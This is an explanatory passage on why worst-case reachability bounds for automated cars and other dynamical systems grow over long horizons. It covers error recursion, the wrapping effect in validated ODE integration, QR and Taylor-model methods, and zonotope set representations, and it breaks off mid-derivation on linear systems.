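# Growth of worst-case uncertainty over long planning horizons

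## What a worst-case safety proof claims and why its bound grows

A worst-case safety proof is a calculation showing that a machine stays out of danger under every circumstance within stated limits. Engineers use it for automated cars, robots, aircraft, circuits and power grids. The most common form is reachability analysis, in which they compute every state the system could get into and check that none is dangerous. Testing cannot replace this. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) points out that simulated runs give no formal guarantee because they never cover every possible scenario.

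The set of possible states usually widens as the prediction extends further ahead, and eventually it includes a dangerous state. The proof then fails, even if the real machine was never at risk.

### The basic terms, with a car

The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) uses four numbers for a car in traffic: two position coordinates, speed and heading. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns the present state into the next one. A *disturbance* is an unknown influence that the engineer assumes stays within a stated bound, such as a gust of wind or, when the task is to predict another car, its driver's braking and acceleration. The *horizon* is the number of steps or length of time the prediction covers. The *reachable set* at a given time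 contains every state the system can be in at that time, for all allowed starting states and disturbances.

Suppose the other car drives at 20 metres per second, can brake at 8 metres per second squared and can accelerate at 4. After one second it is between 16 and 22 metres further on, so its range of possible positions is 6 metres long. After two seconds the range is 24 metres long. After four it is 87 metres long, because the hardest braking would have stopped the car at 25 metres and full acceleration would have carried it to 112. The calculation is correct, since the car really could be at either end.

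Few systems are this simple. For many kinds of dynamics, Althoff and colleagues explain, no algorithm can decide in a finite number of steps whether the system can reach a given state. Engineers therefore compute an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every reachable state and may contain others. A method is *sound* if it always produces such a set. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one such tool, describes the usual procedure, which starts with a box of possible states, computes a new box that contains all their successors, and repeats. If no box touches the unsafe region, the system is safe up to the horizon. If a box does touch it, the test is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states that the system never reaches.

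The safety guarantee depends on the prediction model. Koschi and Althoff require the model's reachable set to contain the reachable set of real traffic at every time the prediction covers. They count only behaviour that complies with traffic rules, so their guarantee is conditional on road users obeying those rules. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, the software tool for these predictions, drops its assumptions about a road user once it detects that the road user has broken a rule. Weaker assumptions enlarge the predicted area and leave the automated car less room.

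A proof also doesn't cover what happens after its horizon. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a robot's plan that meets every constraint within the horizon but ends with the robot moving too fast to brake before hitting an obstacle just past the horizon. This is why engineers want long horizons.

### How a bound can be true and useless

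It is easy to make a sound prediction that is not useful. "The other car is somewhere on this continent" is sound for the next hour, but it is a *vacuous bound*, a true bound so wide that it rules out nothing of interest. The 87-metre stretch is not much more useful to a driver waiting to merge into that lane, who would have to treat all of it as occupied.

Designers of working systems have had to compromise because of this growth. *Safe planning and control under uncertainty for self-driving* (2020) considers worst-case sets over-conservative for the whole planning horizon and uses them only for the first half-second. Others accept smaller sets that are sometimes wrong. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) infers a nearby vehicle's likely movements from its recent behaviour. In simulation, its predictions were right every time at one and two steps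 ahead, but only 77% of the time at ten. The paper does not regard the late errors as critical because the method recomputes at every step. That may be reasonable for a planner, but it does not give a worst-case proof of safety.

### Three sources of growth

A computed set can widen for three different reasons, and a remedy for one of them does little for the others.

*Real spreading* comes from the system itself. Disturbances add up, and unstable dynamics push nearby trajectories apart. The 87 metres are of this kind.

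*Model error* is the difference between the behavior the equations predict and how the machine behaves. An engineer who knows the braking force only to within 10% has to allow for every force in that range at every step.

*Computational slack* comes from the arithmetic. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) give a small example in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*. The function 1 − |x − 1| takes values from 0 to 1 when x runs from 0 to 2. They split it into a difference of two increasing functions and bound each piece separately. One split yields the interval from −2 to 2, and another yields −1 to 1. Both intervals are sound, but the first is four times as wide as the true range purely because of how the function was written. In a long proof, such losses feed into the next step, and Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) warn in *Robust Verification of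 Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that they can make a proof fail.

Simulating many runs can help test whether the spreading is real. Every state that a simulated run reaches is reachable under the model, so the runs give a minimum size for the true set, while the over-approximation gives a maximum. If the runs fill the computed set, the growth is real. If they stay close together while the computed set grows, the growth is probably slack, though the runs may have missed part of the true set. In *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) studied how many random starting points are needed to locate the reachable set to a given accuracy in systems without disturbances. The number grows with the factor by which distances stretch over the horizon, raised to the power of the number of state variables. With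 six variables, doubling that factor multiplies the required runs by 64. They also proved that, in the worst case, no method that uses only the end points of independent runs can avoid this exponential growth. Even a guarantee that the runs missed little probability does not help much, because a thin or detached piece of the set can have almost no probability and still reach the unsafe region.

To see how much the allowance for model error widens the set, the engineer recomputes the set with that allowance halved, then with it at zero. These trial sets show how much of the width a better model could remove, but they prove nothing about the real machine.

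An engineer can test for slack by refining the computation, with shorter time steps or more detailed shapes, and seeing whether the set shrinks. For linear systems the error normally falls in proportion to the time step, but many tools save memory by replacing the set at each step with a simpler one that encloses it. Althoff and colleagues note that shorter steps then generally no longer reduce the error. The classic case is repeatedly enclosing a rotating box in an upright box. An engineer who shortens the steps and sees no improvement may therefore wrongly conclude that the growth is real.

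*Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2022) gives a cleaner test for linear systems. Its algorithm computes an outer set that contains the reachable set and an inner set that lies within it. The system is proven safe if the outer set stays clear of the unsafe region, and proven able to reach an unsafe state if the inner set enters that region. If neither happens, the algorithm refines both sets and checks again.

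### The error recursion

A short calculation covers all three sources at once. Let r(k) be the largest possible distance, at step k, between the predicted state and the true one. During the next step the dynamics can stretch that distance by at most a factor L, the *Lipschitz constant*. The step also adds a fresh error of at most ε, which lumps together the disturbance, the one-step error of the model and any slack. Adding the two contributions gives

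r(k+1) ≤ L·r(k) + ε.

Starting from r(0) = 0, the bound is ε after one step, Lε + ε after two, and L²ε + Lε + ε after three. After k steps it is ε(1 + L + … + L^(k−1)), and the sum behaves in three ways:

- For L < 1 old errors fade, and the bound never exceeds ε/(1 − L).
- For L = 1 errors add up without growing, and the bound is kε.
- For L > 1 the bound is ε(L^k − 1)/(L − 1), which grows exponentially.

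An error r(0) in the starting state adds a further L^k·r(0).

The result is old. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves a probabilistic version and cites 1972 work by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz for the same compounding of errors. Recent papers on learned models often restate it, and *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (Bhand and Joshi, 2026) gives the closed form above. *SJEPA* (2026) concludes that a model can be accurate over one step and still diverge over many. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) attributes this to repetition, because each step applies the model to an input that is already slightly wrong.

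The recursion holds only if the constant L is valid on all the true and predicted states being compared, a condition the proof in *ATLAS* (2026) makes explicit. If a prediction drifts out of the region where L was established, the recursion gives no bound for it. The bound can also be loose, because L is the worst stretching anywhere and in any direction, and a system that stretches distances in one place may shrink them in another. One also can't simply read L off from data. Bhand and Joshi ran pairs of states forward 20 steps and recorded how much the distance between them had grown, leaving out the most extreme 5% of pairs. They say explicitly that this figure can't be used to certify anything.

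### The longest provable horizon

Suppose the predicted path keeps a distance B, the safety margin, from the nearest unsafe state. The proof holds for as long as r(k) ≤ B. For L > 1, setting ε(L^N − 1)/(L − 1) equal to B and solving for N gives the longest provable horizon:

N = ln(1 + B(L − 1)/ε) / ln L,

rounded down to a whole step. The one-step error ε sits inside a logarithm, and that is why accuracy buys so little. Halving ε adds at most ln 2/ln L steps, the time in which the system doubles a distance, and the next halving adds no more than that again. Here are the horizons, in steps, for a margin of B = 2:

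| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0.9 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| L = 1 | 20 | 40 | 200 |
| L = 1.1 | 11 | 16 | 31 |
| L = 1.2 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| L = 1.5 | 5 | 7 | 11 |

At L = 1 a tenfold gain in accuracy buys a tenfold horizon. At L = 1.5 it buys six more steps.

### A worked example with one variable

The row for L = 1.2 belongs to a system simple enough to follow by hand:

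next x = 1.2x + u + w.

One can picture x as a cart's displacement from the top of a smooth ridge. The further the cart is from the top, the harder it rolls away. The control u is a push of at most 0.3 in either direction, and the disturbance w is a gust of at most 0.1. The cart starts at exactly 0 and is safe while |x| ≤ 2.

With the control switched off (u = 0), the possible positions form an interval around 0. Its *half-width*, the distance from the centre to either edge, is 0.5(1.2^k − 1) after k steps. That is 0.74 at step 5, 1.65 at step 8 and 2.08 at step 9, so the proof fails at step 9. Halving the disturbance extends the proof from 8 steps to 12, and cutting the disturbance to a thousandth extends the proof to 45. Even with no disturbance, an uncertainty of 0.01 in the starting position would end the proof after 29 steps.

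This interval is exact. Nine gusts of 0.1 in the same direction carry the cart to 2.08, so refining the computation cannot shrink the interval. Random simulation would almost certainly miss this outcome. If each gust is drawn independently and uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, only about two runs in a trillion leave the safe range by step 9. Someone who looked at a million such runs would see a comfortable margin and blame the failed proof on a loose bound. Simulating with the disturbance at its extremes as well as at random avoids this mistake.

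The example can also include the other two sources, rounding and model error. If the program rounds each half-width up to one decimal place, the interval reaches 2.2 at step 8, so rounding alone shortens the proof by one step. If model error accounts for 0.04 of the 0.1 and gusts for the other 0.06, a perfect model would extend the proof from 8 steps to 11.

### Where to start when a proof fails

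Tightening the computation is the sensible first remedy because it takes only machine time and leaves the system and its assumptions unchanged. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) limits that time by refining the time step only as far as the safety check requires. The second remedy is to improve the model with better measurements, which can justify a smaller ε. For an unstable system, this extends the proof by a few steps before further improvement stops being worth the effort.

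After that, the engineer has to change the recursion. Feedback, meaning control that reacts to each deviation, can bring the effective L below 1, and a fresh measurement can reduce r(k) during a run. If the proof still can't cover the horizon, the remaining option is to prove something that doesn't require long forward prediction, such as that the system can never leave a certain set of states, or that the machine can always come to a safe stop.

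## Propagating boxes through differential equations: the wrapping effect

Differential equations are the longest-studied case in which better mathematics can remove computational slack. A differential equation gives the rate at which each number in the state changes, as the laws of motion do for a planet or a car. Ordinary software computes one approximate solution, while *validated integration* computes a set guaranteed to contain every solution from every allowed start, even with rounding errors. Ramon Moore began this work in the 1960s and soon observed that his computed boxes could grow exponentially even when the set of true solutions inside them was not growing.

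### Interval arithmetic and the dependency problem

Moore used interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with an interval that contains it. Adding [a, b] and [c, d] gives [a + c, b + d]. Subtracting [c, d] from [a, b] gives [a − d, b − c], because the difference is smallest when the first number is smallest and the second is largest. The product runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd. The program rounds every lower end down and every upper end up, so the interval still contains the true result after rounding.

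These rules treat every interval as independent of the others, which causes the *dependency problem*. If x lies in [1, 2], then x − x is 0, but the subtraction rule gives [−1, 1]. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, give the example x/(1 + x) on the same interval. The true range is [1/2, 2/3], but direct evaluation gives [1/3, 1], which is four times as wide. Rewriting the formula as 1 − 1/(1 + x), where x appears only once, gives the exact range. Long formulas can rarely be rewritten this way.

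### One validated step

Given a box of possible states at one moment, the program computes a box for a time h later in two stages.

The program first looks for a *rough enclosure*, a larger box V that contains the solutions throughout the step. It picks a candidate V, multiplies the rates of change over V by the interval [0, h], adds the starting box, and checks that the result lies inside V. If the check succeeds, a standard theorem guarantees that every starting state has exactly one solution for the whole step and that it stays in V. If the check fails, the program enlarges V or shortens the step. The check is necessary because some differential equations have solutions that go to infinity in finite time.

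The second stage is a Taylor step, which starts with the initial state and adds h times its rate of change, h²/2 times the rate of change of that rate, and so on up to a chosen order. The truncation error depends on the next derivative at some unknown moment during the step. The program evaluates that derivative over all of V, which covers every possible moment, and adds the result as a remainder.

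For example, x′ = −x describes a quantity that decays in proportion to its size. With a starting value anywhere in [0.9, 1.1] and a step size of h = 0.1, the guess V = [0.7, 1.1] passes the check and narrows to [0.79, 1.1]. A first-order Taylor step is x − 0.1x plus a remainder between 0.003 and 0.006. Evaluating this with interval arithmetic gives a box about 0.22 wide, although the true set's width has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.18. The extra width again comes from the dependency problem, since x appears twice. Writing the step as 0.9x brings the box very close to the true width. Moore's general version of this rewriting moves the centre of the box separately and multiplies deviations from the centre by a matrix S, which describes how the step stretches and rotates small differences.

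The remainder can also make the computed width grow. All solutions of x′ = −λx with λ positive decay to zero, but Nedialkov and Jackson (2001) proved in *Some Recent Advances in Validated Methods for IVP's for ODE's* that the computed width still grows without limit if the step is too long. By their criterion, this growth occurs for the first-order step above when λh is greater than about 1.24, whereas the unvalidated version of the same formula is stable up to λh = 2.

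### The rotating box

Under the equations x′ = y and y′ = −x, every state circles the origin at constant speed, completing one turn every 2π units of time. A square of starting states rotates without changing its size or shape.

A program that stores only upright boxes has to enclose the turned square in a new upright box. If the square had half-width r and turned by an angle θ, the new box has half-width r(|cos θ| + |sin θ|). It includes four corner triangles that no solution has entered. At the next step the program turns those corners too, as though they held real states, and encloses the result again. This is the *wrapping effect*. After one full turn the box has grown as follows:

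| Angle per step | Steps per turn | Growth of the half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 4 | none |
| 45° | 8 | 16-fold |
| 30° | 12 | 42-fold |
| 10° | 36 | 199-fold |
| 1° | 360 | 480-fold |
| towards 0° | unlimited | towards e^(2π), about 535-fold |

A single wrapping widens the box by a factor of at most 1.41, since the smallest upright box around the turned square is never wider than that. The width grows much more when each step wraps the box left by the step before. With very small steps, a half-width of one millimetre grows to about half a metre after one full turn and 287 metres after two.

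Shorter steps therefore make this bound worse. They reduce the Taylor remainder but add wrappings, which matter far more here. *Wrapping Effect and Wrapping Function* (Anguelov and Markov, 1998) proved that for certain methods the computed boxes tend to a limit, the wrapping function, as the steps shrink. The wrapping effect is absent only if that limit equals the best possible box, so a bound that stops changing with shorter steps may still be far from the true set. A higher-order Taylor formula, which permits longer steps, can help more than a finer time grid.

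### Letting the coordinates move with the set

Moore proposed in 1965 to let the coordinate axes move with the set. The program stores a centre c, a matrix B whose columns are the current axes, and a box r of coordinates along those axes. The set consists of all points c + Bs with s in r. In the general form that Nedialkov, Jackson and Neher (2016), in *On the Blunting Method in Verified Integration of ODEs*, describe, one step runs as follows:

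1. Move the centre with the Taylor formula, and collect the new errors in a small box z around 0.
2. Compute the matrix S for this step.
3. Choose new axes B′.
4. Compute the new coordinate box, r′ = (B′⁻¹SB)r + B′⁻¹z.

In the last line, the program must multiply the matrices together before applying them to r. Otherwise, it wraps the set several times. Everything else depends on the choice of B′. Keeping the original upright axes gives the direct method and all of its wrapping.

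The *parallelepiped method* sets B′ = SB, so the axes turn and stretch exactly as the set does. (A parallelepiped is a box with slanted sides.) For a linear system, the bracket in step 4 becomes the identity matrix, so old errors pass through without wrapping and only the small new errors in z need enclosing. This removes the growth in the rotation example.

This method fails when the system stretches some directions more than others. Consider a step that preserves distances along one diagonal of the plane and halves them along the other. After 20 steps, both columns of B point almost exactly along the preserved diagonal, and the parallelepiped is long and thin. To enclose a small upright square of new error of size ε in a shape with these slanted sides, the program needs a set of half-width 2²⁰ε, about a million times larger. Numerical analysts call a matrix like B *ill-conditioned*, and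 eventually the computer cannot reliably invert it. The method works well only if all eigenvalues of the step matrix have the same magnitude. (Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches the directions it does not turn; a rotation has complex ones.) Neher and colleagues call breakdown "a rule rather than an exception".

Rudolf Lohner's *QR method*, from a 1988 thesis, keeps the axes perpendicular. The program computes SB as before and sorts its columns from longest to shortest. A standard QR factorization then keeps the direction of the longest edge as the first axis and makes each remaining edge perpendicular to those before it. Perpendicular axes never become ill-conditioned, and inverting their matrix only requires swapping rows and columns. Each step still adds some wrapping, because a rectangle has to enclose a slanted shape, but the rectangle turns with the set and lines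 up with its longest side.

Neher and colleagues compared these choices on three linear systems with three variables, starting from a box of half-width 0.001 and aiming for time 100:

| Method | Shrinking only, at unequal rates | Rotation only | Shrinking and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (upright boxes) | reaches 100 | stops at 76.5 | stops at 85.5 |
| Parallelepiped | stops at 52.6 | reaches 100 | stops at 75.2 |
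| QR | reaches 100 | reaches 100 | reaches 100 |

### When the QR method works, and the blunting alternative

In *A New Perspective on the Wrapping Effect in Interval Methods*, Nedialkov and Jackson explained this success by treating wrapping as a problem of numerical stability rather than geometry. A validated method propagates interval widths using the absolute values of a matrix's entries, so errors that would cancel in the real system add up in the bound. The resulting overestimation depends on how much faster the absolute-value matrix grows than the true one.

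For linear systems with constant coefficients, the growth of the QR bound depends on the eigenvalues. If they all have different magnitudes, the bound's growth rate approaches the true rate, and the bound is not much larger than the error of an ordinary Taylor method. This happens because the QR method repeats the calculation that numerical software uses to find eigenvalues, so its axes converge to the natural directions of the system. If the dominant eigenvalues are a complex pair, as in a system that mainly rotates, the axes never converge and the growth rate oscillates. The proof is weaker in this case, though the bound normally stayed close to the ordinary error in Nedialkov and Jackson's examples. The QR method can also fail badly, as in an example by Wolfgang Kühn that Nedialkov and colleagues cite.

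*Blunting*, a method by Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino, lies between the parallelepiped and QR methods. *Recent Advances in the Validated Integration of ODEs* defines it as taking the parallelepiped's edges and pulling each one away from the edges before it, by adding a multiple of the direction perpendicular to them. Increasing this multiple, called the blunting factor, moves the result from nearly the parallelepiped method to nearly QR.

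Nedialkov and colleagues proved that blunting and QR behave alike in the long run on linear systems whose eigenvalues differ in magnitude. They also tracked how an error from the first step grew under each method for four matrices, and the results varied over shorter runs. QR did better throughout on a matrix with distinct negative eigenvalues. Blunting did better after about 40 steps on a matrix with four equal eigenvalues, and small blunting factors did much better than QR on one with a dominant complex pair. On a symmetric matrix, blunting did better for about 280 steps, after which most versions performed about equally. They found "no clear winner" and warned that the factor of 0.001 that Berz and Makino suggested can leave the axes badly ill-conditioned. The analysis doesn't cover nonlinear systems, so a user with a nonlinear problem has to try both methods.

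### Taylor models and shrink wrapping

Rotating the axes does not help when the set bends. A *Taylor model* can follow a curved set because it stores the state as a polynomial in the starting values, plus a small remainder interval. The program adds and multiplies the polynomials symbolically, so the polynomial part of x − x cancels to exactly 0. Only the remainder and the high-order terms that the program drops go through interval arithmetic.

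Neher and colleagues work through the system u′ = v, v′ = u², starting from u = 1 + a and v = −1 + b, where a and b are each at most 0.05 in size. After a time of 0.1 the first variable is

u = 0.904667 + 1.01a + 0.1b,

plus a remainder between −0.00006 and 0.00008. The possible values of u span about 0.11, and nearly all of that is in the polynomial, which still shows how u depends on the start. The second variable contains the term 0.1a², which bends the set. Lohner's program AWA, which uses the QR method, gave up on this system at time 3.75. Berz and Makino's Taylor-model program COSY Infinity was still producing enclosures at time 6.

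The remainder is still a box, however, and it wraps. On the three linear tests above, plain Taylor models reached time 100 with bounds of 10²² or more. *Shrink wrapping* deals with this by absorbing the remainder into the polynomial:

1. Remove the constant term and multiply by the inverse of the polynomial's linear part, so that what remains is close to the identity.
2. Bound the nonlinear terms and their derivatives.
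3. From these bounds, compute a factor q slightly above 1.
4. Enlarge the polynomial's range by means of q until it covers the old set and the remainder together, and reset the remainder to zero.

The new set is a little larger, but the program can again treat all of it symbolically. The procedure inverts the linear part, so it has the parallelepiped method's weakness, and on the three linear tests it succeeded only for pure rotation. *Preconditioning*, which applies Lohner's perpendicular axes to the linear part, allowed Taylor models to succeed on all three.

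The original theorem behind shrink wrapping is wrong. Makino and Berz multiplied the polynomial's output by q, but Bünger (2017), in *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited*, found counterexamples in which the enlarged set leaves out possible states. Makino and Berz had assumed that stretching a set pushes its edge outward along every axis, which is true of boxes but not of curved sets. In one counterexample the missing sliver is too thin to see on a plot, but leaving out any possible state makes a method unsound. Bünger's correction stretches the polynomial's inputs instead. In its simplest form, the factor is q = 1 + r/(1 − nt), where n is the number of variables, r is the half-width of the remainder, and t is a bound on the partial derivatives of the nonlinear terms. Bünger warns that results from programs that used the original theorem may not be correct.

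The extra accuracy takes much more computing time. Bünger compared programs on the orbit of an asteroid whose starting position was known to within an interval of width 10⁻⁷ in each coordinate. AWA took five seconds to cover 5.5 years and bounded the first coordinate to a width of 0.0009. Bünger's corrected Taylor-model program reduced that width to 0.00012 but took about two hours, on a different computer. AWA broke down after 7.4 years and Bünger's program, which had no preconditioning, after 7.6. A version of COSY with QR preconditioning and blunting still worked at 23 years.

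### Covering the boundary with many small boxes

A solver can also follow a curved set with many boxes. Zhang and Yap (2026), in *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, divide the starting box into pieces and integrate each one separately. If the result for a piece is too wide, their algorithm splits that piece and tries again. The final boxes cover the whole true set and extend beyond it by at most a chosen tolerance ε. The algorithm always finishes if the solutions exist up to the horizon, whereas most validated solvers guarantee only that any answer they produce is correct.

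A faster variant covers only the boundary. Different solutions never meet, so the edge of the starting box always maps to the edge of the final set. The algorithm therefore integrates only the faces of the starting box and fills in the interior afterwards. Zhang and Yap tested how the work grows with the horizon T, at ε = 1:

| T | Van der Pol: initial boxes | Van der Pol: widest side of the result | Predator–prey: initial boxes | Quadratic: initial boxes |
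|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.35 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.50 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.76 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 56 | 2.81 | 12 | 11 |

The Van der Pol system, a standard model of a self-sustaining oscillation, needed at most 10 initial boxes up to T = 2 but 56 at T = 4. The paper gives two different run times for T = 4 (2.4 and 20 seconds), both far above the 0.15 seconds at T = 2. Results for the other two systems, a predator-prey model and a simple quadratic equation, hardly changed.

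Zhang and Yap also compared their boxes with those of VNODE-LP and CAPD, two established solvers that use versions of Lohner's method. The widths differed by only a few per cent on several problems, but the new boxes were much tighter on others. For the predator–prey system at T = 4, the new algorithm bounded the first variable to within ±0.40, while the other solvers gave bounds wider than ±3.2. At T = 5.5 the other solvers returned no bound. The boundary variant was faster than the full cover on long runs with two variables, but slower on both three-variable systems in the comparison. Filling the interior can also be difficult in higher dimensions. The current program uses ordinary machine arithmetic, so its output is not yet a rigorous proof.

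Splitting alone does not prevent wrapping. When Zhang and Yap ran their algorithm on the rotating box using the direct method, the number of boxes kept rising although the true set stayed the same size. With Lohner-type axes, the algorithm needed 85 boxes at every stage of the rotation.

### Real spreading, and how to recognise it

A sound set can't be smaller than the true one, whatever shape or arithmetic is used. The cart on the ridge has only one variable, so nothing can rotate, and its interval is exact. The interval grows because the system is unstable. In a chaotic system, nearby solutions separate exponentially even while the motion as a whole stays bounded.

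One test for slack uses the *logarithmic norm* μ, a number computed from the equations that limits how fast two solutions can separate. *Global, rigorous and realistic bounds for the solution of dissipative differential equations* (Neumaier, 1993) proves that the distance between them grows by at most a factor of e^(μt) over a time t. If a computed set grows faster than that, the excess is slack. For the rotating box, μ is 0 in ordinary straight-line distance, so all of the growth is slack. But μ depends on how distance is measured. With distance measured by the largest coordinate, as an upright box does, μ is 1 and the limit over one turn is e^(2π), which matches the 535-fold growth in the table, so a large μ does not prove that the spreading is real.

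Tightening the tolerance ε can prove that a set really spreads. Zhang and Yap's Van der Pol set started 0.2 wide. At T = 1 its computed width was 0.505 with ε = 1, 0.387 with ε = 0.1 and 0.383 with ε = 0.01. With ε = 0.01 the boxes can extend at most 0.01 beyond the true set on each side, so the true width is at least 0.363, ignoring rounding. The set therefore spread to nearly twice its starting width, and most of the width above 0.363 in the first result was overestimation.

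Comparing methods is quick but gives weaker evidence. On the Lorenz system, a well-known chaotic model with three variables, a starting half-width of 0.001 grew to 228 at T = 1 with the direct method, but only to about 0.04 with VNODE-LP, CAPD and the new algorithm. Nearly all of the 228 is therefore overestimation, and the agreement on 0.04 suggests that most of the remaining 40-fold growth is real. Simulating the system from two opposite corners of the starting box would help confirm this.

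When the system's possible states really do spread apart, smaller boxes describe the spread more precisely but can't reduce it, because together they must still cover every state the system can reach. Zhang and Yap's limit on the number of boxes grows in proportion to e^(nμT) for n variables, the same pattern that Liu and colleagues found for random simulations.

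## Choosing a shape for the reachable set

A program that computes reachable sets has to store each set in some standard shape. Upright boxes are the simplest, but the rotating square shows how poorly they can fit the true set. Other shapes fit more closely, but they need more memory or make part of the calculation harder.

Suppose the next state is Mx + w, where M is a matrix and w is a disturbance. A proof needs up to four operations. A *linear map* multiplies every state in the set by M. A *Minkowski sum* adds every possible disturbance to every state. A test checks whether the result touches the unsafe region. An *intersection* keeps the states common to two sets, which an engineer needs when a measurement rules some states out or when the system switches modes. A map, sum or intersection is exact for a given kind of shape if the result is always a shape of the same kind. Otherwise the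 program has to enclose the result in a larger one of that kind, which adds slack.

### Seven shapes compared

Besides the box, there are six common choices. A *polytope* is a convex body with flat faces. Linear maps are easy to compute from a list of its corners, and intersections from a list of its faces, but converting one list into the other is NP-hard. *Sparse Spectrahedral Shadows for State Estimation and Reachability Analysis* (2025) puts the practical limit at about five dimensions. Even a box in 20 dimensions, which has only 40 faces, has more than a million corners.

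An *ellipsoid*, or stretched ball, can be described by just a centre and one matrix. It suits Gaussian noise, whose confidence regions are ellipsoids, as *Ellipsotopes* (2021) points out. But the Minkowski sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so adding the disturbance at each step means enclosing the sum in a new ellipsoid, which introduces slack.

A *support function* describes a set by how far it extends in each direction. For a direction ℓ, it gives the largest value of ℓ·x over all states x in the set. The support function of a Minkowski sum is the sum of the two support functions, and applying a linear map to a set only changes the direction in which the program evaluates the function. These operations take little computation when only a few directions matter. But intersections need approximation, and support functions can't show that a set is empty.

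A *zonotope* consists of a centre and a list of vectors called generators. A *constrained zonotope* adds linear equations that limit how the generators may combine. According to *Sparsity-Promoting Reachability Analysis and Optimization of Constrained Zonotopes* (2025), it can represent any bounded convex polytope. A *polynomial zonotope* can be curved, and *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) shows that it can represent any set that a Taylor model describes.

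Kochdumper and Althoff (2020), in *Constrained Polynomial Zonotopes*, list the operations that each shape handles exactly. The table below adds constrained zonotopes, the safety test and the cost for n variables and h generators:

| Shape | Linear map | Minkowski sum | Intersection | Test against a flat boundary | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | slack | exact | exact | exact | 2n numbers |
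| Ellipsoid | exact | slack | slack | exact | about n²/2 numbers |
| Polytope | exact | exact | exact | exact | can grow exponentially with n |
| Zonotope | exact | exact | slack | exact | n²h multiplications per map |
| Constrained zonotope | exact | exact | exact | exact, by linear programming | as for a zonotope, plus the equations |
| Polynomial zonotope | exact | exact | slack | usually slack | as for a zonotope, with more terms after nonlinear steps |
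| Support function | exact | exact | slack | exact | n² multiplications per map and direction |

*Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) assumes that the running time of linear programming, a standard optimisation method, grows with the 3.5th power of the problem's size, so a problem twice as large takes about 11 times as long. Kochdumper and Althoff's shape combines polynomial and constrained zonotopes and handles linear maps, Minkowski sums and intersections exactly. However, the safety test is at least as hard as for a polynomial zonotope. The shape's description also grows with each operation, so a long proof eventually requires simplifying it.

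### How zonotopes work

A zonotope with centre c and generators g₁ to g_h contains every point

c + β₁g₁ + … + β_h g_h,

where each coefficient β lies between −1 and 1. In the plane, two generators give a parallelogram, and each further generator usually adds a pair of parallel sides. The description is very compact. Fifty generators in ten dimensions can describe a body with 5 billion faces.

Multiplying the formula by M gives Mc + β₁Mg₁ + … + β_h Mg_h, which is again a zonotope, so applying a linear map is exact. For a Minkowski sum, the program adds the two centres and joins the two lists of generators. The largest value of ℓ·x is ℓ·c + |ℓ·g₁| + … + |ℓ·g_h|, because each coefficient can independently take whichever of 1 and −1 makes its term largest.

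For example, take a system that turns the plane by about 37° per step, with a disturbance |w| ≤ 0.1 on the second variable:

next x = 0.8x + 0.6y
next y = −0.6x + 0.8y + w

The start is a square of half-width 1 around the origin, with generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). After one step the generators are (0.8, −0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0.1), where the last one is the disturbance. After two steps they are (0.28, −0.96), (0.96, 0.28), (0.06, 0.08) and (0, 0.1). Adding up absolute values gives the half-widths:

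| Step | Generators | Zonotope: half-width in x and y | Upright boxes: half-width in x and y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.40, 1.50 | 1.40, 1.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.30, 1.42 | 2.02, 2.14 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.44, 1.50 | 2.90, 3.02 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.63, 1.62 | 4.13, 4.26 |

The zonotope represents the reachable set exactly. Suppose states with x + y ≥ 2.5 are unsafe. At step 2 the largest x + y in the zonotope is 0.68 + 1.24 + 0.14 + 0.1 = 2.16, so the system is safe at that step. Even the smallest upright box around the same set would fail this test, because its top-right corner has x + y = 2.72.

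### Order reduction

The example gains one generator per step. A system with six independent disturbances gains six per step, so it has more than 6,000 after a thousand steps. Each new step multiplies all of them by M. Programs therefore limit the *order*, which is the number of generators divided by the number of variables. When a zonotope exceeds the limit, the program encloses it in another zonotope with fewer generators.

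*RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) divides the usual methods into two groups. Boxing methods replace the surplus generators with a box. Girard's method uses an axis-aligned box, Combastel's uses one to replace the shortest generators, and the PCA method rotates the box to fit the surplus. Absorption methods, such as Scott's, lengthen some of the remaining generators until they cover the surplus.

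Suppose the program in the example allows only four generators. At step 3 it boxes the three shortest, (0.096, 0.028), (0.06, 0.08) and (0, 0.1), and replaces them with (0.156, 0) and (0, 0.208). The half-widths at step 3 don't change, but at step 4 the half-width in y is 1.74 instead of 1.62. The increase comes from the wrapping effect, which now applies only to the generators that the program boxed.

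### Linear systems without wrapping

For a linear system with a fixed matrix, a program can avoid this loss by changing the order of the calculation. After k steps, the reachable set is the Minkowski sum of

MᵏX₀ and W + MW + … + Mᵏ⁻¹W,

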